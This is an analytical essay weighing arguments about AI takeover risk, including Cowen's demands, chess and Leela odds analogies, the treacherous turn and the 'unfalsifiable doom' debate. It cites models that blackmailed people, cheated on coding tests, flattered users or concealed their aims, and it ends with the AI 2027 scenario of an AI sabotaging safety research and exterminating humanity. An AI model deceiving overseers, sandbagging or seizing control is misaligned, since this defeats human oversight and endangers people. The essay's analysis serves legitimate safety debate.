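The first two replies are good reasons not to act on a tiny, made-up probability, but they don't apply to a forecaster who gives takeover a 10 percent chance. A critic who compares that forecast to Pascal's mugging must first show that the probability is tiny, and pointing out a missing mechanism is rarely enough to show this. Even if the missing mechanism reduced the odds by a factor of ten, a 20 percent probability would fall only to about 2.4 percent.

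### Cowen's request for a model

On the same podcast, Cowen said that he had asked many well-informed people whether there was "any actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes his comparison with COVID and climate change, where people may dislike the models but can examine them and test them against data. He said that nobody had produced a single model in about 20 years of serious discussion of AI and existential risk. He didn't want to dismiss the idea and invited those who held it to "join the discourse of science".

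People offered Cowen several models. One commenter pointed to a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which divides an AI catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities, but doubted that Cowen would like it. Another commenter had built a small simulation of how well AI systems' aims match what people want. In it, the match improves at first, then quickly gets worse once the systems are better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The builder called the simulation too simple to be strong evidence and sent it to Cowen, who reportedly agreed that it was "cool, but not actual evidence".

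In *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*, Samuel Dylan Martin suggested a model called MTAIR, which runs from the development of advanced AI to irreversible damage and makes the probability of each step depend on the one before. A month before the podcast, New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) had answered a post on Cowen's blog by pointing to an equation by Rohit Krishnan. Krishnan based it on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying a series of guesses.

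Cowen was therefore wrong that nobody had produced a model, unless he meant one tested against data. He was right about the simulation, though, because its result depended on its builder's assumption that deception would overtake oversight. Nobody can test a full model of extinction by AI the way epidemiologists test theirs, since there are no past cases to compare it with. But researchers can test parts of one, for example by measuring whether human overseers catch fewer deceptions as AI systems become more capable.

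Cowen had made a better request that April to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks had argued that natural selection probably favors AI systems over humans, and put the probability of doom above 80 percent. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen asked for a model like those in economics and evolutionary biology, and named two assumptions it should include. One was that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, so these systems will evolve to please, at least for a while. The other was that people can give AI systems incentives to do good work, as employers do with workers they can't watch all the time. If the systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

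Hendrycks could tell from this request what an answer should contain, and the answer could have favored either side. A model might show that systems that please people stay harmless, or that the most successful systems please people by deceiving them.

It was also fair to ask more of someone so confident. Moving from a credence of 20 percent to 80 percent takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 16, while moving from 20 percent to 30 percent takes evidence that multiplies them by only about 1.7. Likewise, a skeptic who goes from 20 percent to 0.1 percent divides the odds by about 250, and so owes an even stronger argument than Hendrycks does.

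### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Cowen (2023) had also argued that nobody can predict what AI will do, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had any real idea of the changes to come. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely and existential risk from AI is one "distant possibility" among many. He concluded that people should go ahead with AI.

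The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accused Cowen of a "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is concluding that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander looked for a stronger version of the argument and rejected three candidates.

The first was that disasters on this scale are so rare that the probability should stay very low unless there is a strong argument for raising it. Alexander replied that the answer depends on what you compare AI with. The risk looks close to zero if you compare it with the major inventions since agriculture, since none of about a hundred has killed humanity, but close to 100 percent if you compare it with the roughly dozen times that a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor. The second comparison is weak, because some of those predecessors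 may have evolved into their successors instead of being killed off by them. Still, Alexander is right that Cowen needed to argue for one comparison over the other.

Alexander also considered the argument that extinction is only one of many possibilities, so it can't be very likely. He imagined a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might have died long ago. Anyone can keep adding harmless possibilities to the list without making the ship any safer.

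Alexander also considered the rule that people should treat a claim as false until someone proves it. He recalled doctors who said early in the COVID pandemic, before anyone had studied the question, that there was no evidence the virus spread between people.

However, Alexander's own rule for complete uncertainty is no better. He wrote that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 percent probability. But someone who knows nothing about AI could divide the future into "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies", or into "everyone dies", "some people die" and "nobody dies". The first division gives extinction 50 percent and the second gives it about 33 percent. Alexander did say that his own 33 percent estimate came from thinking hard about the question.

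The best defense of Cowen is that he never said things would be fine. He expected great upheaval, supported work on making AI safe and had funded some of it. His main point was that "ongoing stasis" is not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. If the United States stopped developing AI, it would still face an uncertain future, without AI's benefits and perhaps with China in the lead.

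In terms of the threshold, Cowen argues that a halt would add some risks as well as remove some. Suppose a halt lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 8 percent but raised the chance of an equally bad catastrophe from other causes by 3 percentage points. The halt would then be a bad precaution even if it had no other drawbacks. Cowen gave no such figures, but this is a sound way to argue against a halt. It doesn't count against less drastic precautions, and Cowen didn't use it that way.

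Cowen also distrusted the arguments for doom because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated society will hold together. He thought people who discuss the future for long enough therefore become pessimistic. If so, convincing arguments for doom will appear whether or not doom is coming, which makes them weak evidence. But a listener who ignores them is left with the probability they started with, and Cowen didn't give his. A "distant possibility" might mean 1 percent or 10 percent, and many precautions are worth taking at 10 percent but not at 1.

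There is some tension between this agnosticism and Cowen's request for a model. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can build a reliable model of them, and a commenter on his challenge said that trying would be a "pretense of knowledge". Cowen could reply that this is why nobody should be as confident as Hendrycks. That is a good reply to someone who forecasts 80 percent, but not to someone who says 10 percent and admits to being unsure.

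### Asking worriers to bet

Three years later, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggested that people who fear an AI catastrophe spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which are contracts that pay out if the price of an investment falls below a set level. He meant puts that pay out only after a large fall. The journalist Tom Chivers had seen no point in betting on a fall, because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with some chance that it would kill everyone. Cowen replied that many of the bad scenarios include frightening intermediate stages, when people could cash in well before everyone died. He suspected that worriers don't buy puts because, deep down, they don't expect things to be so bad.

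Whether that inference is fair depends on the mechanism. Puts make sense for someone who expects a series of worsening disasters, but they would be useless in a scenario that the psychologist Pinker (2026) quotes critically in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in which the Dow Jones index passes one million before AI exterminates humanity. The journalist Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which is consistent with expecting a boom first. So Cowen, who says the bad scenarios usually give investors time to profit, also has to explain how events would unfold. Even if the worriers were insincere, that would be a reason to give their testimony less weight, but it would not show that AI is safe.

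### Extraordinary claims

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a broader demand in June 2023. He called the belief that AI might kill everyone unscientific and extreme, and asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how people would know that they were getting into a danger zone (Andreessen, 2023). The last question is the most practical, because a forecaster can answer it by naming warning signs that evaluators can test for, such as AI systems that can copy themselves to other computers and avoid shutdown.

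Andreessen also wrote that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a similar argument from the popular press. According to this argument, a dangerous superintelligence could arise only after people had passed several checkpoints, such as building it, automating the whole economy and giving it access to weapons, and they could step in at any of these. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people will have chances to intervene. But they don't think the later checkpoints would help much, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. It might, for example, make its own money in financial markets or manipulate public opinion.

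This reply depends on the assumption that someone will build such a system, and Andreessen could reasonably ask for evidence of that. But the checkpoint argument has a similar gap. It shows at most that people could prevent a catastrophe, while Andreessen needs to show that they would. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off. Anyone who relies on this argument needs to explain how people would notice and who would have the power to act.

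The rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is sound if "extraordinary" means very improbable given what people already know. A perpetual motion machine is extraordinary because it would violate well-tested laws of physics. If a claim starts at one in a million, evidence has to multiply its odds by about a million to make it as likely as not. But to raise it to a 1 percent threshold for action, the evidence has to multiply the odds by only about 10,000. So evidence too weak to make an extraordinary claim likely may still be enough to justify a precaution.

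People also call claims extraordinary because they sound strange or would matter enormously if true. Pinker opens his essay under the heading "Really? Really?", which conveys how strange the scenario sounds but gives no reason to think it improbable. The size of a disaster also isn't evidence that it won't happen.

AI takeover doesn't violate any known law of nature, so its starting probability has to be based on something else. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A 10 percent forecast is therefore ordinary among people who know the technology. The survey is some evidence for such a forecast, but researchers who build AI aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects on society, and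 many of them have heard the same arguments, so their estimates may not be independent.

The estimate can also depend on which parts of the forecast a person finds surprising. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. A skeptic can accept that AI will do more and more of the work of building better AI, and still want much stronger evidence that this will happen within a few years. In a discussion of *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, one participant saw no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that it is much more likely in a decade when progress has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously than in an average decade. This is a good reason not to base the estimate on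 the whole history of technology.

Some skeptics treat "nothing drastic will happen" as a default that needs no support. Expecting little change is reasonable when conditions are stable, but few people on either side think they are. Cowen signed a July 2026 statement called "We Must Act Now". Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) quotes its warnings that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy on an unprecedented scale. Fortune (2026) reports that Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, described economists as "driving in the fog", but the signatories still called for action. People who expect economic upheaval needn't expect extinction, but they can't appeal to a default on which little changes.

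Assuming that AI is dangerous until someone proves it safe isn't neutral either. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten described the two sides as playing "null hypothesis football", with each trying to make its own view the default when nobody proves anything. Institutions choose such defaults by asking which mistake is worse. Drug regulators make companies show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, while criminal courts presume innocence. These rules determine what to do when evidence is lacking, but they don't change how likely it is that a medicine is harmful or a defendant is innocent.

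### Testing whether a demand is fair

A fair demand for an explanation should apply to the rival claim too, so Andreessen should offer his own testable hypothesis about how people would keep control of AI. If Cowen wants a model from someone who says 80 percent, he should also want one from someone who says 0.1 percent. Someone who says 10 percent should still give reasons, but needs less evidence than either of them.

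The person making the demand should also say what would satisfy it. In the Dover trial, each side could accuse the other of changing the standard because Behe hadn't specified in his book what would count as an answer. Cowen's request on the podcast had a milder form of this problem, since someone could build the mathematical model he asked for and then learn that it wasn't evidence. His request to Hendrycks was much clearer because he named the assumptions he wanted to see.

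Finally, people should be able to meet the demand with knowledge they have or could reasonably get. Nobody can supply a tested model of human extinction by AI. The model Cowen asked Hendrycks for is more feasible, because economists and biologists already know how to study selection and incentives mathematically. If several capable teams built such models and found that AI systems turned against people only under far-fetched assumptions, Hendrycks would have good reason to lower his estimate by much more than the one point Cowen jokingly asked for.

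## Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Forecasters who can't say how an AI takeover would happen often answer that they don't need to, because anyone can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. This is true of chess, but it supports a forecast about AI only to the extent that a contest between AI and humanity would share the features that make chess results predictable.

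Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the argument with Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that nobody could predict its moves without playing at least as well as it does, but that it is easy to predict who will win. They expect that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, their actions will likewise become harder to predict, while it will become easier to predict that they will reach whatever outcome they are steering toward.

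Yudkowsky made a version of this argument in *Belief in Intelligence*, first posted on the blog Overcoming Bias in October 2008. A weak player trying to guess former world champion Garry Kasparov's next move can only pick the move that looks best to them, and they would pick the same move for a lesser grandmaster. According to Yudkowsky, a weak player who believes that Kasparov is the better player expects the game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. This is a real prediction, because a draw or a loss would count against it.

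The same essay gives an example from outside chess. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict a single turn. You only need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

Yudkowsky later called this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. To build a machine that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves, since anyone who could predict them could play as well. They still knew it would steer the game toward a win.

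An outcome can also be predictable when no intelligence is involved. AI Impacts, a research group, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom is as large as the disks, so nobody can predict the ball's path. But anyone can predict that it will end up at the bottom, because the table slopes. In each of these examples, the person predicting knows of something that makes very different routes lead to the same end, such as gravity, a friend's intentions or Stockfish's skill. A forecaster who predicts an AI takeover without saying how it would happen needs to know of something similar.

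### What a rating difference predicts

In chess, ratings show how much more skilled one player is than another. Under the Elo system, if D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Each 400 points of difference multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten.

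The blogger titotal worked through an extreme case in the June 2023 post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* An online calculator put titotal's rating at about 1,100, while Stockfish 14's was an estimated 3,549. The difference is 2,449 points, and 10^(2,449/400) is about 1.3 million, so the Elo formula gives titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million.

Nobody has checked this by playing a million games, and titotal warned that the formula is crude for such large rating differences. The real chance is probably lower, about as low as the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. But the formula uses only the two ratings, which come from the results of earlier games, and no information about moves.

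### How much of this carries over to AI

The forecast that Stockfish will beat an amateur is reliable because there is a long record of results, the rules are fixed, both sides start with equal material, and everyone knows that Stockfish plays to win.

There is no record of contests between AI and humanity, so nobody can give AI a rating for them. People can measure how AI systems do in smaller contests, but even a long winning record can mislead. After programs had mastered the board game Go, people began to find ways of playing that, according to Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026), would lose to a relative newcomer but easily beat the program. The programs' earlier results hadn't revealed this weakness because their opponents hadn't looked for it, as people fighting for control of their future would.

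The rules of the real world aren't fixed like those of chess. A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes, does know that it won't upset the board. An AI acting in the world might do the equivalent. titotal thinks that secrets, new technology, betrayal and the much larger number of possible strategies all favor the more intelligent side. This seems right, but people also have options that a chess player lacks, such as cutting off the opponent's electricity. Another difference is that some things, like the pinball, are unpredictable for any intelligence, and a long plan that depends on them will fail. An AI could reduce this problem by adjusting its plan as it went, as a driver does when a road is closed. Open rules probably make intelligence more valuable, but they also make the result harder to predict than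 in chess.

AI least satisfies the condition that the forecaster knows the player's goal. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he could predict the outcome of Kasparov's games because he understood Kasparov's goals. But he and Soares say in their book that the preferences of a mature AI would be "practically impossible to predict". If so, the chess argument shows only that the AI would get what it wanted, whatever that was. To conclude that people would lose, a forecaster needs a further argument, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to seize resources that people depend on. Stockfish's success at chess is not evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true.

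A chess game also has exactly two players, and one can win only if the other loses. Several AI systems might have conflicting aims, and some might side with people or trade with them. Anyone who forecasts an AI takeover has to explain why the situation would come to resemble a two-sided game.

### Stockfish without its queen

titotal tested what happens without the remaining condition, equal material. Chess players have long removed some of the stronger player's pieces to even out unequal games, which they call giving odds. titotal used the website Lichess to remove pieces from Stockfish's side and played against the program at its highest level, where it looked 22 moves deep and took one second per move.

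By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's extra material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 8% | titotal lost all of a few games |
| Rook | 15% | About 20 games before the first draw, and 30 more before the first win |
| Two bishops | 18% | titotal won two games out of four |
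| Queen | 30% | titotal won nine games out of ten |

The method was to avoid serious mistakes and trade pieces at every opportunity. With an extra queen, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30. Trading all the knights and bishops made it 27 against 18, which raised the advantage from 30 to 50 percent and left Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 90 percent is about 380 points stronger than the opponent. The missing queen was therefore worth about 2,800 rating points.

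An advantage in resources helps only a side that can use them in time. Removing one of Stockfish's rooks helped titotal much less than removing both its bishops, although a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and had lost most of the lead by the time the extra rook could help.

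A material advantage in chess helps skilled players more than unskilled ones. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Humanity has far more factories, soldiers and power stations than any AI system has today, but their value in a conflict would depend on how well people worked together to use them.

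titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity facing a superintelligence to an amateur facing a grandmaster. Miles argued that there was no point in going into the details of the fight, because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. "All I need is an extra queen," titotal replied. The same reasoning would have shown that Stockfish must win without its queen, and it didn't. In the real world, titotal suggested, an AI that people caught early might face all the world's militaries while still relying on humans for electricity and computers.

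### Engines built to play from behind

Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for this experiment, though few people realized it in 2023. The program picks its moves as though the other side will reply perfectly. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so its search gives little preference to moves that would confuse a human.

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, built versions for odds games. Their ordinary networks had also played badly with pieces missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), a network without its bishops seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence". The developers then trained networks on games in which Leela gave up a knight and faced an engine that imitates strong human players (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024). The new version played 18 games without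 a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing two and losing two. An older program, Komodo, had won only three of 21 games against grandmasters at the same odds.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast chess players, then lost 14 to 2 to Leela when it played without a knight. When Leela played without a rook, he lost 9.5 to 4.5 and, as Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, was surprised that the larger handicap hadn't helped more. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest fast players, won 20 to 14.

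People do better against Leela when they have more time. At a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, 17 players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played without a rook and at blitz speed, the pace of a game that lasts a few minutes. Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew eight and lost five. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates its strength under these conditions at 2,321, about 600 points below the 2,909 estimated at the same handicap when its human opponents had only about three minutes. Even with the extra time, every player who beat Leela did so with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. Whether people had minutes or months to respond would likewise matter a great deal in a conflict with AI.

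These results overturn titotal's figures. In blitz, a person now needs to be nearly as good as an international master to break even when Leela has no queen. An amateur like titotal would almost certainly lose at the handicap that had been easy against Stockfish. The rules and pieces were the same, but the developers had trained a program for the position and opponents it would face. An estimate based on the 2023 experiment of how large an advantage would keep people safe would have been badly wrong within two years.

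However, titotal's more general claim has held up, because the program still loses when its handicap is large enough. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects results at many handicaps, with a warning that they probably overstate the program's strength. One commenter there, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, reported beating Leela within about ten tries when it played without bishops or knights. The commenter traded pieces until Leela had so few moves left that they could check each one for danger.

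So intelligence can make up for a larger disadvantage in resources than most people would guess, but not for an unlimited one. Nobody knows which chess handicap corresponds to the position of an AI in a data center. People partly control that position, because they decide which networks, bank accounts and factories an AI can use. An AI that had to fight before it had any of these might be like a player with only a king, while an AI that people had already put in charge of most of the economy might be like a player with an extra queen.

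A reader of titotal's post objected that a hostile AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak, and that detecting deceit is also a contest of intelligence. In chess, both players can see the whole board and know when the game has begun. If an AI could choose when to start, it would wait until the handicap was gone. This objection is strong, but it depends on the AI being able to hide its aims for as long as people could still stop it.

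### Does a superintelligence win by definition?

The chess forecast isn't circular, though the claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity can seem to be, as if calling a system superintelligent already assumed that it wins. Stockfish's rating summarizes past games, and the forecast is about a game it hasn't played yet, so a run of losses to amateurs would refute the forecast.

The claim that a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity becomes circular if "superintelligent" means able to defeat humanity from any starting position. A superintelligence would then win by definition, but nobody could tell whether a particular system was one until the contest was over. Skeptics would instead doubt whether anyone will ever build one.

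It is better to define the word by skills that people can test separately, such as research, planning, persuasion and hacking. Swoboda and colleagues' definition does this by mentioning planning and persuasion. But an AI that meets such a definition isn't guaranteed to win. Stockfish is better at chess than titotal by any measure, yet it lost nine games out of ten when it played without its queen. A forecaster therefore has to argue that the AI's lead in skill would be large enough to win from the position it was in.

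An AI wouldn't need to be better than people at everything to beat them. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish misjudges because it counts extra pieces as an advantage. It still beats every human, since opponents can rarely steer the game into such positions. A skeptic who points out a weakness in AI should therefore explain how people could exploit it. The Go players who beat stronger programs had found an exploitable weakness.

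Even if the chess argument were perfect, it would cover only part of a takeover forecast. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance that people will build a superintelligence, a 30 percent chance that its aims would then conflict with human control, and a 90 percent chance that it would win the conflict. Multiplying these gives a 13.5 percent chance of takeover. If the chess argument convinced this person that the AI was certain to win, that chance would rise only to 15 percent.

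### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

Some forecasters say people couldn't foresee how a superintelligence would win even if they tried, as in Walsh's comparison with a dog that can't imagine thermonuclear war. This makes their claim hard to test, because it explains in advance why some of the evidence would be missing. In 2015 the legal scholar John Danaher pointed out that some philosophers of religion defend belief in God in a similar way.

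Opponents of theism argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. But a lot of suffering seems pointless, such as that of a deer that burns unseen in a forest fire. They conclude that some suffering probably is pointless, and so there is probably no such God. Philosophers known as sceptical theists reply that humans understand very little about what is good and what depends on what. The deer's suffering might serve a purpose beyond human understanding, so nobody can conclude that it is pointless just because it seems so.

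As Danaher argued in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a parallel argument. Critics had suggested keeping an AI in a closed environment, testing it repeatedly, and releasing it only if it always behaved well. Bostrom answered that an unfriendly AI might behave well until it was too strong for anyone to oppose, and then take a "treacherous turn". It might even fail some tests on purpose to seem less capable. So seeming safe doesn't prove that an AI is safe.

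Critics of sceptical theism say it has absurd consequences. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. For all the theist knows, the child's suffering serves some greater good, so they cannot tell whether they should help. Danaher thought the treacherous turn might have similar consequences. If AI systems can hide their abilities, one of them might already be doing so. In 2015 it could have been Google's self-driving car or Watson, the IBM computer that had won a television quiz.

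If it is absurd to suspect Watson, people should abandon or revise the idea of a treacherous turn and put more trust in careful testing. If it isn't, Bostrom wasn't worried enough, and people should shut down all AI research and hope it isn't already too late. Danaher didn't choose between these conclusions, but he wanted people in the debate to settle how seriously to take a merely possible scenario.

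The dilemma is less stark if good behavior can be stronger evidence for some systems than for others. Suppose a safe AI passes a certain test 95 percent of the time. An unsafe AI that can't recognize the test passes 20 percent of the time, so a pass divides the odds that the AI is unsafe by almost five. An unsafe AI that recognizes the test and hides its aims passes as often as a safe one, so a pass is no evidence of safety. Watson almost certainly couldn't do this, so it really was absurd to suspect it of hiding its aims. Today's leading models can probably often tell when someone is testing them, so their good behavior in tests is weaker evidence. Researchers can also measure how well a model deceives people while it is still too weak to do much harm, a kind of test nobody can run on God.

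Danaher also mentions an objection by the philosopher Lovering, which causes more trouble for forecasters who rely on human ignorance. Arguments for God's existence depend on claims about what God would do. If humans can't know what God would do, sceptical theists lose those arguments too. Similarly, a forecaster who says that nobody can understand how a superintelligence would think can't also be confident that it would want people's resources. The chess argument avoids this problem because the player's goal is known and only the moves are unknown. Forecasters who apply it to AI can likewise say that people wouldn't foresee the AI's methods, but they need evidence about its aims.

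### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In November 2025, the founders of the AI company Mechanize made a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They accused Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could count against. They agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask for direct evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence, but they wanted the theory to make testable predictions about earlier systems and said it made none.

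Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike any in its training data, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is weak evidence, because companies train their models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence.

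They are right that a mere possibility is no reason for suspicion. But the cookies seem safe mainly because people have long experience of coworkers, who almost never poison anyone. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems powerful enough to profit from betrayal. If a friendly AI and a deceptive one would behave the same way today, then today's behavior isn't evidence for either and shouldn't change how likely a person thinks deception is, and the cookie example doesn't show how likely they should have thought it was to begin with.

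In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users excessively and drove some of them into delusions. They say this is what one would expect if AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues object that blackmail, cheating and flattery are human vices, so the list fits human drives better. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replies that some behavior is stranger, such as one model's obsession with spirals, and that human drives would hardly be reassuring, since humans have committed genocide. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum also argues that a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous.

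Yudkowsky and Soares made their theory more testable than their critics allow by citing this list. If blackmail and cheating support the theory, then a series of more capable models that did neither, even when they had the chance and there was no sign of a test, would count against it. Forecasters who count bad behavior as confirmation can't dismiss good behavior as an act unless they can explain how to tell when a model is pretending.

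S.K. also explained why people don't catch models plotting. No known model could survive without people or take over, so a model that wanted to do either would gain nothing by trying. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that attempts should become more common as models become better able to carry them out. Another commenter on the forum argued that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument can be a good reason to expect them. That is right if the argument's premises are true, and researchers can test some of those premises now. Barnett and colleagues, for instance, dispute the premise that training gives developers little control over a model's aims. They say training shapes a neural network much more precisely than evolution shaped human motives.

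The two sides also disagree about how the danger would develop, and this disagreement does lead to different predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one try. Methods that work on an AI too weak to kill everyone must still work the first time they are used on one that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some situations but not others. They compare this to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but can't take over the world. During that period, people would see problems and fix them, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If Barnett and colleagues are right, repairs made on weaker systems should keep working on stronger ones. If repairs regularly stop working as systems become more capable, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

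The charge of unfalsifiability also applies to optimists. If people who forecast takeover and people who forecast safety both expect everything to look normal until the last moment, a normal year doesn't favor either forecast. An optimist who cites that year as evidence has to say what a more worrying year would have looked like.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on a route

The lack of an account is almost no evidence against a claim if nobody could have been expected to have one, as with Jupiter's moons before telescopes. Suppose, as with Driesch's larvae, that the chance of having an account is 2 percent if the claim is true and 1 percent if it is false. Lacking one then lowers a 10 percent credence in takeover only to 9.9 percent. A critic who rejects the claim because nobody can describe the route gives the missing account far too much weight.

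But the lack of a specific route doesn't support the forecast either. Someone could just as well predict that a superintelligence will make everyone happy by methods that no human could foresee, and the missing route would be equally unsurprising. Yudkowsky and Soares do describe a route, in a story about an AI called Sable, but they don't claim that events would follow it. Most of the support for their forecast has to come from evidence about the skills and aims of AI systems.

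Some of that evidence will arrive before any takeover could. A person who predicts that Stockfish will win can also predict that it will probably be ahead by move 30, and your friend's car should be closer to the airport halfway through the drive. AI forecasters can make similar intermediate predictions.

| What people could measure | Would support the forecast | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
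| The largest handicap at which AI systems still beat human defenders in realistic exercises | It keeps growing with each generation of models | It levels off while the models' other skills improve |
| Whether models that get better at mathematics and coding also get better at persuasion and at planning against opponents | They do, without special training | They need separate training for each skill |
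| How often overseers catch models that are hiding something | Less often, even with better tools | As often or more often |
| What models do when they could gain from breaking the rules and see no sign of a test | More capable models break them more often | More capable models break them less often |
| Whether safety methods developed on weak models work on stronger ones | They often stop working without warning | They keep working, or fail in ways people notice and repair |

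The first three rows are about whether an AI could win, and the last two are mainly about whether it would try, or whether people could prevent it from trying. Someone who forecasts a takeover needs evidence on both points. If models became both more capable and more reliable, that would be evidence that AI could become very powerful, but evidence against a takeover.

Such measurements could change a credence substantially. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that overseers will catch less over the next few years if the takeover claim is true, and a 40 percent chance if it is false. If they do catch less, the odds rise by a factor of 1.75, and a credence of 10 percent becomes about 16 percent. If they don't, the odds halve and the credence drops to about 5 percent. Three independent results of this strength would raise a credence of 10 percent to about 37 percent if they all supported the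 claim, and lower it to about 1.4 percent if they all went against it. Real results would probably be less independent, because a single advance in training could change several measurements at once.

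## How to judge a detailed AI takeover scenario

Some forecasters describe, step by step, how AI could take over. It is hard for readers to decide how far such a story should change their minds, because each added detail makes the story less likely to come true but can make it easier to believe.

### What the published scenarios claim

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over the coding and then the research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. During 2027 they improve until they exceed people at every intellectual task. China steals an earlier model, which leaves OpenBrain only a few months ahead. Staff find signs that a new model, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

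In one ending, the company keeps racing. Agent-4 designs its successor to share Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. Executives and officials rely on the successor for more and more decisions, and robots build more robots. The American and Chinese AI systems then support a treaty that appears to secure peace but serves only the AIs. In 2030, once they can survive without people, the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

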